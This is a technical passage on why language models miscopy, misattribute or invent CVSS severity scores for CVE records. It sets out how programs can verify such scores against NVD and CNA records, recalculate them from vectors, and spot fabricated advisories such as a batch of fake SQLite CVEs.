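In the study's format, a record starts with the CVE number, followed by the description, the references, the affected products and then the scores. If software cuts the end of a long record to fit the context window, it removes the scores. If it cuts the beginning instead, it removes the number, and the model may then fail to recognise the record. Something like this may have happened with CVE-2016-9733. LLaMA 3 replied that it had no information about that flaw, only data about another IBM product line, Rational Collaborative Lifecycle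 Management. It may have been reading the product list of the right record, though the researchers didn't establish the cause.

A model can also make errors when reading a record that fits in its context window. Chopra and colleagues found that accuracy on long records was 70% to 80% for facts near the beginning or end, and 0% to 50% for facts in the middle. Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle".

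In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on a similar task, using 1,298 questions about long JSON responses from services such as hotel booking and company filings. When the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral-large's by 91%. The models did best when the answer was near the end, which suggests that a format with the scores there would work better.

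Newer models are less affected by where information appears in the context, but not in every case. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested reasoning problems placed among other text. When that text contained worked solutions, four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, had smaller performance drops than older models on problems in the middle. When it contained only questions, the drops persisted in all four.

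A longer input can make a model less accurate even when the model finds the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports, in a study of five models and four tasks, that accuracy fell on longer inputs even after the researchers removed all distractions. Shortening the input reduced the loss of accuracy.

### Fields that look alike

The base score, exploitability subscore and impact subscore appear close together in a record, and all three are small numbers with one decimal place. An older record can hold all three for both v2 and v3. The question "What is the impact score?" then has two correct answers, and the ChatNVD questions didn't name a version. The expected answer for CVE-2016-9733, 2.7, is a v3 value. A single partial impact in v2 gives 2.9, so a model that reads the wrong set can be off by only 0.2.

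Kate and colleagues saw both kinds of confusion when they examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A model asked for the area of one type of hotel room gave the area of a different type. Models also made errors when the JSON had several fields with similar meanings, such as "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy".

Sources can also disagree, as with the SAP flaw. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of security tests for language models, gives the example of CVE-2025-3484. NVD and the Zero Day Initiative, the CNA for this flaw, both describe a network attack that requires no user interaction, which scores 9.8. The answer key for one test, AthenaBench, had a local attack that requires user interaction, which scores 7.8. Most of the models' answers agreed with the published record, and the test marked them wrong. For another flaw, CVE-2021-42141, the audit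 cites a 7.5 that appears on NVD's website but comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, so a model that calls it "NVD's score" has named the wrong source.

The audit also found a doubtful answer in SECURE, the test by Bhusal and colleagues. Some of the errors researchers count against models are therefore errors in the answer key, so published error rates for reading records may be slightly too high.

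### The wrong record, or the wrong memory

A model can also accurately copy a score from the wrong flaw's record. This can happen when a search fails, or when the user has only a description and the model supplies the CVE number itself. In the test by Abdullah and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the wrong CVE number for six of the 100 real advisories.

Retrieval systems also introduce errors. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a plain retrieval system reached only 57.6% accuracy, and suggests that noisy passages may have misled the model. In the paper's example, the model rejected a statement that CVE-2024-5022 affects Firefox for iOS, which the paper attributes to messy formatting and the word "Focus" in the retrieved text. But Firefox Focus is a separate app, so the model may have been right.

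A model's training can also override the text in its prompt. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites a test in which researchers altered a drug dosage in the prompt and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. The same could happen when NVD revises a well-known score, because the record has the new number but the model has seen the old one many times. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) proposes a retrieval system for conflicting knowledge about CVE records and reports higher accuracy than ordinary retrieval.

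### What newer models get wrong

Nobody seems to have repeated the ChatNVD test with current models, so the best recent evidence comes from general tests of data extraction. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a required JSON format. On written text, GPT-5.4 followed the format in 99.97% of cases, but only 82.5% of its values exactly matched the answer key. GLM-4.7 had the highest match rate, at 83.0%.

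Copying a severity score is probably easier than answering these questions, many of which required models to combine facts from two paragraphs. An answer of "United States" also got no credit if the key said "American". The researchers switched off reasoning or set it to the minimum, and about 3% of the answer key may have been wrong. So the results don't mean that GPT-5.4 would miscopy one score in six.

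A tidy format is no evidence that a value is correct. Singh and colleagues also tried software that forces a model to follow the format. In a test on meeting transcripts with three models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. One transcript gave the target market's age as "15 to 35 years", but a model filled in "25 to 35". A wrong impact score, such as 5.5 instead of 5.9, would look just as normal.

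Other studies found the same gap between valid output and correct output. In one subject area of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF files, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed. The model that produced the reference answers for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) always followed the required format, yet about a third of its values needed correction.

A model may also make up a value for a field that is missing from the record. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated by a program from a database. At 32,000 tokens, about the length of the CVE-2022-33248 record, the best models correctly answered around 98% of questions about facts in a single document. Roig also asked about people and things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and about fields missing from particular documents. The best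 model, GLM 4.5, made up answers to 1.2% of these questions, while the median model made up answers to about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, every model made up answers to more than 10%.

Being good at finding facts didn't stop models from inventing them. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but made up answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer. With severity scores, a question such as "What is NVD's v4.0 score for CVE-2023-0017?" is risky because the record has no such score. Roig didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, which may do better or worse.

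### Fetching the field by program

Chopra and colleagues suggest better training data, fine-tuning, summaries of long inputs, and checking each answer against trusted data. The check is the most useful safeguard for scores. Summaries are risky if a model writes them, because it can miscopy the score at that stage. A simpler solution is not to pass the score through the model at all.

The program should first take the CVE number from the user or the scanner report, request the matching record from a published database, and confirm that the record it receives has the same number. If the model had to work out the number from a description, a person should compare that description with the one in the record before going further.

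Next, the program reads the score from a fixed place in the record. In the SAP record from the ChatNVD paper, the three scores are here:

```
impact → baseMetricV3 → cvssV3 → baseScore        9.8
impact → baseMetricV3 → exploitabilityScore       3.9
impact → baseMetricV3 → impactScore               5.9
```

The field's path identifies the CVSS version, and the program should also store who assigned the score. If the field is missing, the program should return "not published" and never silently substitute a score from another CVSS version or organisation.

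A person should write and test this program once, because letting the model write new code for every question is less reliable. When Kate and colleagues switched GPT-4o from reading the JSON to writing code that reads it, 14% of its answers to simple lookup questions went from right to wrong, and only 1% from wrong to right. Code did help with harder questions that required filtering or adding up entries.

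The model then writes the explanation with a placeholder where the number belongs, and the program fills it in:

```
Model writes:   NVD's v3.1 base score is {{nvd_v31_base_score}}.
User sees:      NVD's v3.1 base score is 9.8.
```

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on tasks such as summarising basketball games from tables of statistics. In 20 summaries per model, more than 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right field, even with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some failures were visible because the program couldn't fill a placeholder, which happened in 4% of GPT-3.5's summaries in the worst case. People checked the text about 20% faster because each number was linked to its source.

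The remaining risk is that the model picks the placeholder for the wrong field, which puts a genuine number under the wrong label. Long, explicit names such as "nvd_v31_impact_subscore" should make this less likely than names such as "score2". Offering the model only the fields the answer needs also helps. The severity level should have a placeholder too, or the model may write "High" next to a 9.8.

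If the model has to read the record itself, the program can trim it first. Kate and colleagues cut their JSON to the parts needed for each answer, about a twelfth of the original length, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points depending on the model. They treat this gain as an upper limit because a real system doesn't usually know where the answer is. A program trimming CVE records does know where to look, because the scores are always in the same fields.

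### Checking every number in the answer

A model can ignore the placeholders and type its own number, so a final check has to cover the finished text. Solatorio of the World Bank designed a system for this. The model must tag each number with the identifier of a source value. Before the user sees the answer, a separate program compares the number with that value and marks it as verified only if they match. Numbers with no tag, or with a tag that matches no source value, stay unverified. The display software adds the mark, so the model can't fake it by writing "verified" in its answer.

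Solatorio's system lets each organisation decide how closely numbers must match. Rounding may be acceptable for economic statistics, so that "6%" is accepted for a growth rate of 5.7%. Severity scores need an exact match, because rounding 8.9 to 9 would turn a High score into a Critical one.

The tags matter because matching bare numbers is unreliable. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tried a simple program that searched the finished text for values from the data and linked each one to a field. It picked the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because different fields often share a value. A search for "3.9" anywhere in a CVE record could match an exploitability subscore that the model has mislabeled as a base score. A program should compare each number with the field its label names, and block or flag any score it can't match.

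An exact match shows only that the model copied the number correctly, so an answer that misreads it as "3.9 out of 10" would still pass. The check also doesn't show whether the organisation that published the score judged the flaw correctly.

Some scores appear only in running text, such as a vendor's advisory, with no field to fetch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a stricter way to extract numbers from scientific papers that would also suit advisories. Two models each extract the number and a word-for-word quotation of at least eight words that contains it, and a program keeps only the results they agree on. Another model is then given the quotation, but not told which number was extracted, and reports the number it finds there. This catches misread and invented numbers. However, an advisory often covers several flaws, so someone still has to check that the quotation is about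 the right one.

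## Checking a score against published records

A model can copy a number perfectly and still mislead the reader if the CVE Program has withdrawn the record or the score belongs to another organisation. Anyone can check for both problems in a browser, and a program can do it through the public interfaces of the CVE Program, NVD and FIRST. The look-up has six steps:

1. Find the CVE number in the CVE Program's list and confirm that the record is published, not reserved or rejected.
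2. Read the description to make sure it is the right flaw, and see whether anyone disputes it.
3. In NVD's entry, note every CVSS score along with its version, its vector and the organisation that assigned it.
4. Pick out the score with the version and source that the answer claims. If the answer names neither, ask for them.
5. Accept the figure only if it matches that score exactly.
6. Save the record and the date of the look-up.

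### Reserved, rejected and disputed records

NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains the three states a CVE number can have. A reserved number belongs to an organisation that hasn't yet published the details. A published number has a full record. Nobody should use a rejected number any more, for example because it duplicates another or the person who requested it withdrew it. Rejected records stay on the list so that people can see they are invalid.

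NVD leaves out reserved CVE numbers, so an empty NVD search doesn't prove that a chatbot invented the number. The CVE Program's list will show whether someone has reserved it. A reserved number has no published CVE record to check a score against, though the vendor's advisory may already give a score.

NVD's interface returns rejected records unless the request includes the parameter `noRejected`. A program that only checks whether NVD has an entry will therefore accept a rejected record, so it has to read the status field too.

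A published record can also have a "disputed" tag, which means someone, often the vendor, disputes that the flaw is a real vulnerability. NVD's API lists these tags in the `cveTags` field. A disputed record can keep its score, so anyone who repeats the score should mention the dispute.

For CVE-2023-0017, the CVE Program gives the state as published, and NVD's data has no tags.

### Finding the right score

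NVD's interface takes a CVE number and returns a record in JSON, with the scores grouped by CVSS version. The copy of NVD's data at GCVE has two v3.1 entries for the SAP flaw, in this order:

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | SAP | NVD |
| Type | Secondary | Primary |
| Availability in the vector | Low | High |
| Base score | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
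| Impact subscore | 5.5 | 5.9 |

SAP's entry comes first, so a program that takes the first v3.1 score it finds will report 9.4 as NVD's score. The records in the ChatNVD test used an older NVD format that had room for only one v3 score, so a program could read it from a fixed path. In the current format, the program has to select the entry by its source.

The "type" field does not reliably show who assigned a score. NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, the documentation for the interface, explains that "Primary" can mean either NVD or a CNA whose scoring NIST has judged to meet a certain standard. NIST audits 10% of these CNAs' submissions. Once it has audited a submission, NVD becomes the primary source and the CNA becomes the secondary one.

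A third score may come from CISA, which adds information to other organisations' records. According to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*, NVD has displayed CISA's scores since July 2024 and attributes them to "CISA-ADP" (Authorized Data Publisher). NVD's older data files don't include these scores, so a tool that still reads those files can miss a score shown on the website.

CISA gave the SAP flaw no CVSS score. In April 2025 it added ratings from SSVC, a different scheme that helps organisations decide how urgently to act. It rated exploitation "none", automatable "yes" and technical impact "partial". The last rating is easy to misread because "partial" is also an impact value in CVSS v2.

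The CVE Program's record has SAP's vector and base score but no subscores, so people need NVD's data to look up an exploitability or impact subscore.

NVD's web pages show each CVSS version in a separate panel, and software that extracts a page's text may pick up only the v4.0 panel. On the page for the SAP flaw, that panel contains "N/A" and a note that NVD hasn't provided an assessment. A chatbot given only this text could answer that NVD never scored the flaw, although its v3.1 score is 9.8.

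With the full data, sorting good answers from bad ones is quick:

| Answer about CVE-2023-0017 | Result |
|---|---|
| NVD's v3.1 base score is 9.8 | Match |
| NVD's v3.1 base score is 9.4 | No match; 9.4 is SAP's score |
| SAP's v3.1 impact subscore is 5.9 | No match; SAP's is 5.5 |
| NVD's v4.0 base score is 9.8 | No match; NVD has no v4.0 score |
| The CVSS score is 9.8 | Can't be confirmed until the answer names a version and source |

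A check should reject a score that is off by even a few tenths. NVD's and SAP's scores differ by only 0.4, so a check that tolerated that difference would accept SAP's score as NVD's.

### Exploitation figures

An EPSS probability needs a separate look-up. FIRST's interface takes a CVE number and a date, and returns that day's probability and percentile. Its history goes back to 14 April 2021, so a reader can check an old figure if the answer gives its date. For example, the probability for CVE-2021-40438 on 28 February 2022 was 0.97224. If the answer gives no date, the interface can list the last 30 days of scores, which may show where the figure came from.

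Exact matching is too strict for EPSS values because people usually round them. The published value for the SAP flaw on 8 October 2026 was 0.15729, so "15.7%" and "16%" are correct roundings, but "15%" is not.

Chatbots may also claim that attackers are already exploiting a flaw. CISA lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. For each listed flaw, NVD's interface returns four extra fields, including the date CISA added it and the deadline for US federal civilian agencies to act. GCVE's copy of the SAP record has none of these fields, so a claim that CISA lists this flaw as exploited would fail the check. The four fields don't include a severity score, so a KEV entry can't confirm a 9.8.

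### Why to record the date

NVD and CNAs revise scores, so a score that fails the check today may have been correct when the model's developer collected the training text, or when a colleague wrote a report. NVD's Change History interface lists the changes to each record and can show whether the score was once correct, although entries from before 2015 are often less detailed.

The dates in the records are not always reliable. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program for CISA, has acknowledged wrong publication times in 87% of its recent records, according to Gooding's *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (2026). Correct dates can also differ between sources. The CVE Program published the SAP record at 03:18 on 10 January 2023. NVD's data gives 04:15 that day, but its web page gives 9 January, probably because the page uses US time.

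It's therefore best to save the whole record with the date you retrieved it. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* did this on a large scale, using a single snapshot of NVD from October 2026 so that later revisions couldn't change its results.

### When NVD has no score

Many look-ups now find no NVD score at all. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of flaws when it adds scores and other details, a process it calls enrichment. The Hacker News (2026) lists them:

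- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, as defined by Executive Order 14028

NVD still lists all other flaws but doesn't schedule them for enrichment. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has supplied one. NIST can still add one if it thinks the CNA's score doesn't fit the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. Anyone can email NIST to ask for a score, but NIST promises only to review the request and schedule the work as resources allow.

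The reason is the volume of submissions, which NIST reports rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST also reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 new records had appeared by mid-September 2026.

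NIST's management also contributed to the backlog. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse. NIST promised to clear it by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

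The inspector general also found that in June 2025, NIST began scoring only flaws that nobody else had scored, though it didn't make this a formal policy. According to NIST's own notice, it scored every submission until April 2026. Whichever account is more accurate, a missing NVD score on a record from late 2025 is no reason to suspect an error in the look-up.

Poleg reports in *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* that NVD gave its own v3 score to over 90% of new records in early 2024, but to only about an eighth by July 2026. For roughly seven in eight new flaws, then, NVD has no v3.1 score of its own, and any that a chatbot attributes to it is wrong.

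More of the older records probably have an NVD score than some headline figures suggest. jericho.blog (2026), a blog critical of NVD, reproduced the counts from NVD's dashboard around the change. Overnight, the queue for analysis shrank from 32,495 records to 3,255, while the category for records with no planned enrichment grew from 94,546 to 123,755, over a third of the database. By 7 May that category had fallen to 46,788, and jericho.blog's *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026) raises the question of where the other 76,967 went. Most of the drop probably occurred because NIST moved records deferred in 2025 to a category called "Modified After Enrichment", in batches, as it had said in April it would. As the name implies, NVD had already analysed those records, so most should have an NVD score.

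NVD's API still uses the old names for these categories, which matters to anyone writing a program to look up scores. "Not Scheduled" on the website is "Deferred" in the API, and "Modified After Enrichment" is "Modified". The SAP flaw has the status "Modified", which means its record changed after NVD analysed it. NVD doesn't routinely review such changes, so a score with this status could be out of date. That seems unlikely for the SAP flaw, because SAP's part of the record still has its original date of 10 January 2023 and the later additions came from others.

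A newer flaw, CVE-2026-53923, affects vLLM, a program for running language models, and can expose other users' data left in a graphics card's memory. NIST's *CVE-2026-53923 Detail* (2026) lists NVD's own v4.0 score as "N/A", and the only v4.0 score is a 5.3 (Medium) from GitHub, the CNA. The page's text also includes the line "Nist CVSS score does not match with CNA score", even though there is no NIST score to compare. A chatbot that reads this line could easily conclude that NIST had published a different number.

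If NVD has no score, the next best choice is the CNA's score, attributed to the CNA by name. The inspector general found that nearly 80% of organisations in the CVE Program were including scores in their submissions by August 2025, and that CISA was scoring submissions that lacked them. So a flaw with no NVD score will often have an official score from another source.

### When the published scores disagree

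NVD and a CNA can score the same flaw differently, as they did with the SAP flaw. NVD's analysts work from the public information available at the time, according to NIST's *CVE FAQs*. A vendor can look at its own code but has a commercial interest in a low score, so neither source is clearly better for every flaw.

The inspector general's own evaluators, working independently, gave consistent scores only 12% of the time. Partly for that reason, the inspector general concluded that scores depend on who does the work and what information they have. The 12% figure comes from one office, so it isn't an estimate of how often NVD and CNAs disagree.

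The possible size of a disagreement is easier to work out, because it follows from the formula. SAP and NVD agree on seven of the eight metrics, and their scores are 0.4 apart. If SAP had instead differed from NVD only in judging that the attacker needs physical access to the machine, its score would have been 6.8, three points lower than NVD's and Medium instead of Critical.

The April 2026 change will make disagreements harder to see, though not necessarily rarer, because fewer records will have two scores. NVD now adds a second score mainly when it doubts the first or when someone asks, so an unusually large share of new records with two scores will be contested, which will distort any count of disagreements.

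A team that uses these scores should decide in advance which source to use first, and which to use next if the first has no score. Otherwise a person or a model can pick whichever score suits the argument. If two published scores fall into different severity levels, the answer should give both, because the choice of score may affect how soon someone fixes the flaw.

### When the flaw does not exist

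In July 2026, someone published a batch of security advisories about SQLite, a widely used database engine, in a new GitHub repository. The reported flaws had CVE numbers and severity scores, some in the Critical range. Berger (2026) reports in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that researchers at the security company JFrog tested six of the flaws and found that none was real.

All six advisories described a "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The JFrog team compared the claims with SQLite's source code for the versions named in the advisories. They then built SQLite from the official code in an isolated environment, added a tool that detects memory errors, and ran the attack code from each advisory as published.

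| Record | Score | What JFrog found in the source code | What the attack code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The function named in the advisory didn't exist in that version | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The file had no changes in the version that supposedly fixed it | Failed as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines were a comment and an unrelated memory request | Ran normally |
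| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The function named in the advisory didn't exist in that version | Failed as invalid JSON |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The advisory cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines | Failed as invalid JSON |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function existed but takes different arguments | Ran normally |

JFrog then reviewed all 55 advisories from the GitHub account behind the repository and concluded that 54 were completely fabricated. The other described a real bug but had unverified details in its CVE record. The evidence is very strong for the six SQLite flaws, since anyone can repeat the tests. Berger gives much less detail about the rest. The claim that a language model wrote the advisories rests partly on GPTZero, a tool that guesses whether text is AI-generated and can be wrong. References to functions and line numbers that don't exist are typical of language models. Whether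 a model or a person invented the flaws doesn't affect the decision about whether to fix SQLite.

The fake flaws got in because nobody had to prove they were real. Berger explains that almost anyone can use MITRE's public form to submit a description and propose a CVSS score, without a real identity check. No later step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. Berger also blames the slowdown at NVD since February 2024, when its analysts stopped providing a second check. That is less convincing, because NIST describes enrichment as adding scores, weakness types, product lists and labels for links, which doesn't include running attack code. A fully staffed NVD might have noticed the contradictions in these records, but it could also have scored them anyway.

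Red Hat, which distributes Linux and publishes its own severity scores, first gave CVE-2026-51302 a 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later. JFrog's table lists 9.8, so this non-existent flaw has had three different scores. JFrog reported its findings to Red Hat, NVD and GitHub's advisory database. The CVE Program can reject a record at any time, so anyone who comes across one of these records should check its current state.

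Some later accounts of the case also contain errors. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes all six SQLite flaws as critical, but three of them have scores in the High range. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* gives 10.0 as the severity of CVE-2026-51302 without mentioning that Red Hat had assigned that score and then lowered it. A chatbot that searches the web may find these articles before it finds the record, which is a good reason to check a score against the record.

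The most useful extra check for a new, alarming flaw is whether the software's maker acknowledges it. SQLite keeps a public list of its known vulnerabilities, and none of the six was on it. The SAP flaw passes this test because SAP assigned the number itself and the record links to SAP's security note. Some software projects don't keep such a list, so a missing entry is a warning sign rather than proof that the flaw is fake. Berger names other warning signs, such as a record with no link to a code change or no product name. Any of these is a reason to have an engineer look at the code before anyone rushes out a fix.

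An exact match proves only that an organisation had published that score for that record on the day of the look-up. The organisation may still have misjudged the flaw. For example, a chatbot that copied the 9.8 for CVE-2026-51302 from a published record would have matched the record, even though the flaw doesn't exist.

The published score may also become a less independent check on a language model. NIST has begun to build a system of AI agents to help enrich NVD records (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*, 2026). It also asked the public to send advice by 13 October on using AI in NVD (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). If NVD's agents and a user's chatbot rely on similar models, both could misread a description in the same way and give the same wrong score.

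## Recalculating a score from its vector

Many new flaws have no NVD score to compare an answer with, and a score that a model worked out itself won't be in any database. But if the answer includes the vector, a program can recalculate the score. The formula always gives the same score for the same vector, so if the answer gives a different base score, that score can't belong to the vector.

### Running the check

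The check for a v3.1 score has five steps:

1. Read the vector from the answer, including its version prefix, and split it at the slashes.
2. Reject it if one of the eight base metrics is missing or appears twice, or if a value isn't on the official list.
3. Calculate the base score and both subscores.
4. Find the severity level for the calculated base score.
5. Compare all four results with what the model wrote, and flag any difference, even one of 0.1.

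In step 2, the program shouldn't fill gaps. If Scope is missing and the program fills in "Unchanged", it produces a normal-looking score based on a judgement nobody made. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), which describes a method for predicting vectors from public disclosures, uses a program that rejects incomplete or illegal vectors before calculating anything. The paper's average errors cover only records with valid vectors, so a system that often produced invalid ones could look more accurate than it is. Anyone running this check on many answers should count the rejections too.

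According to a comment in FIRST's v3.0 calculator code, a copy of which is hosted by the code-analysis service Code Climate, the format test doesn't detect missing or repeated metrics in a vector, so a program has to check for those separately. For v3.1, FIRST publishes JavaScript functions that take the metric values and return the scores, severity levels and complete vector. Someone with only one score to check can use an online calculator instead.

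A mismatch can occur without an arithmetic error if the answer gives a score adjusted for patches or attack tools instead of the base score. For example, v3.1 multiplies the base score by 0.95 when an official fix exists, which turns the SAP flaw's 9.8 into 9.31, rounded up to 9.4. In that case the vector should also contain RL:O, the code for an official fix.

A match doesn't prove that the answer is correct either. SAP's vector for CVE-2023-0017 gives 9.4, so if a chatbot quotes this vector but calls the 9.4 "NVD's score", the recalculation will match and only a look-up will reveal the wrong attribution. A chatbot can also give a matching vector and score for a flaw that doesn't exist.

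### An answer with one impossible figure

Suppose a chatbot gives a v3.1 base score of 8.8 (High), an exploitability subscore of 8.6 and an impact subscore of 5.9, with the vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H. The check gives these results:

| Figure | In the answer | Recalculated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 8.8 | 8.8 | Match |
| Exploitability subscore | 8.6 | 2.8 | Wrong |
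| Impact subscore | 5.9 | 5.9 | Match |
| Severity level | High | High | Match |

A program that compared only the base score would have accepted this answer. The 8.6 would be normal in v2, so the model may have mixed up the two versions in an older record.

The 8.6 also fails a simpler range test that doesn't need the vector, because v3.1 exploitability never exceeds 3.9. Range tests can also catch base scores outside the scale of 0 to 10, which Feng and colleagues found that small models occasionally gave. But if the chatbot had written 3.9, only the recalculation would have shown that the figure should be 2.8.

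If an answer gives both subscores, a reader can also check them quickly against the base score. With Scope Unchanged, the base score is either the sum of the two rounded subscores or 0.1 more. Here the correct subscores add up to 8.7 and the base score is 8.8, while the chatbot's subscores add up to 14.5. With Scope Changed, 1.08 times the sum should be within about 0.2 of the base score, unless the product exceeds the cap of 10. For CVE-2016-9733, the IBM flaw from the ChatNVD test, 1.08 × (2.3 + 2.7) equals the published 5.4.

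### How often a small model contradicts its own vector

In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) measured how often a model's score matches its vector. They used Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model small enough to run on a laptop. The model had to predict the eight CVSS v3.1 metrics, the type of weakness, the base score and the severity level from a flaw's description alone.

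The researchers tested the model as released and again after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single task. They split the records by year because CVE descriptions often repeat one another almost word for word, and a random split could have put near-copies of the test questions into the training data. They used 40,436 records from 2022 and 2023 for training and 10,109 for validation, and kept 36,325 from 2024 for the test. The fine-tuned model scored the whole test set, but the untuned model scored only a random sample of 2,000 because it was slow and wordy.

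They also wrote their own v3.1 calculator and ran it on the vectors of all 86,870 records. It reproduced NVD's base score every time, so a mismatch in the test comes from the model, not the calculator.

| Share of answers | Untuned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Written score matches the model's own vector | 3.4% | 99.8% |
| Written severity level matches the written score | 37.0% | 100% |

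The second row needs no formula. A model only has to know that a score of 7.5 is High and a score of 5.4 is Medium, but the untuned model got this wrong in almost two-thirds of its answers. Step 2 of the check also caught eleven answers that were readable but had an invalid metric, such as a missing Scope or an Availability of "CRITICAL".

These rates are weak evidence about larger models. Phi-3.5-mini is tiny by current standards, and the prompt asked for only a JSON object, with no formula and no room to work through the calculation. The order of the fields can't fully explain the rates, because in both versions of the test the score was listed after the metrics, either in the prompt or, for the fine-tuned model, in the training examples.

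After fine-tuning, the model almost always gave the right score for its vector. It probably learned which scores go with the common vectors, rather than how to multiply the weights, though Dixit and colleagues didn't test this. Even so, the score didn't match the vector in 0.2% of 36,325 answers, which is several dozen mismatches that a program would easily catch.

### When recalculation makes a score worse

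Recalculating from the vector made the untuned model's severity levels more accurate but its base scores less accurate. When Dixit and colleagues replaced the written severity level with the level calculated from the vector, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 43.5%. When they replaced the written base score with the calculated one, the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from NVD's score, grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points.

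The counts for the 2,000 flaws help to explain this. The last row is what remains after subtracting the four levels from 2,000.

| Severity level | NVD | Written by the model | Calculated from its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 266 | 1,247 | 68 |
| High | 742 | 697 | 558 |
| Medium | 951 | 9 | 1,146 |
| Low | 41 | 2 | 15 |
| None of these | 0 | 45 | 213 |

The model called 62% of the flaws Critical and almost none Medium, although Medium is the most common level. The levels calculated from the vectors were more accurate than those labels, but nearly any other method would have been too. A program that always answered "Medium" would have been right 47.5% of the time, more often than the calculated levels were.

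The written scores were less inaccurate than the written labels, so the calculated scores had less room to improve on them. The calculated scores came from poor vectors, only 2.4% of which fully matched NVD's. The 213 answers in the last row may also have caused much of the error. Fewer than 20 of them were unreadable or invalid. Most of the others probably had "None" for all three impacts, which makes the base score 0. NVD's scores in this sample average roughly 7, so about 200 zeros would contribute some 0.7 points to the mean error, enough to explain most of the increase. A program should therefore flag any calculated score of 0.0, because a flaw with no impact is unlikely to have a CVE record.

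The two comparisons also have different baselines, the written label for the gain in accuracy and the written score for the loss. Some of the gain might have come from simply reading the level off the written score, but the paper doesn't give a figure for that.

Recalculating the fine-tuned model's scores from its vectors did not change its severity accuracy (69.9%) or mean error (0.85 points), because the scores already matched the vectors. However, only 48.8% of those vectors were the same as NVD's. For CVE-2024-0003, a flaw in a storage system, the model's score of 9.8 matched its vector, but NVD's score is 7.2 because the attacker needs high privileges.

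The same study tested recalculation on older text classifiers, which work from word frequencies. With logistic regression, recalculation raised the share of Critical flaws found from 50.7% to 73.3%, but the share of Critical ratings that were correct fell from 52.1% to 45.4%. With a random forest, severity accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.0%. Calculating the score from the vector removes arithmetic errors, but any wrong metric in the vector is still used in the calculation.

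If a model's score and vector disagree, it isn't safe to replace the score with the calculated one without further checks. The advantage of the calculated score is that a person can see and correct the eight judgements that produced it. With a model as weak as the untuned Phi-3.5-mini, neither score is usable, and Dixit and colleagues advise against using that model for this task.

### The 9.8 that should have been 10.0

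Larger models make arithmetic errors too. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters as Phi-3.5-mini, both gave 9.8 for the vector with the worst value for all eight metrics. The correct score is 10.0. That vector differs from NVD's vector for the SAP flaw only in Scope, which is Changed instead of Unchanged.

The models reached the same wrong answer in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 used a value supposedly recalled from an official calculator. LLaMA-3.1-405B made up a numerical weight for Scope, which has none.

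The remembered value was probably a real score that belongs to a different vector. With Scope Unchanged, the score is 9.8, a common value found in 10.5% of the 2024 records that Dixit and colleagues used. A range test can't catch this error because 9.8 is a possible base score.

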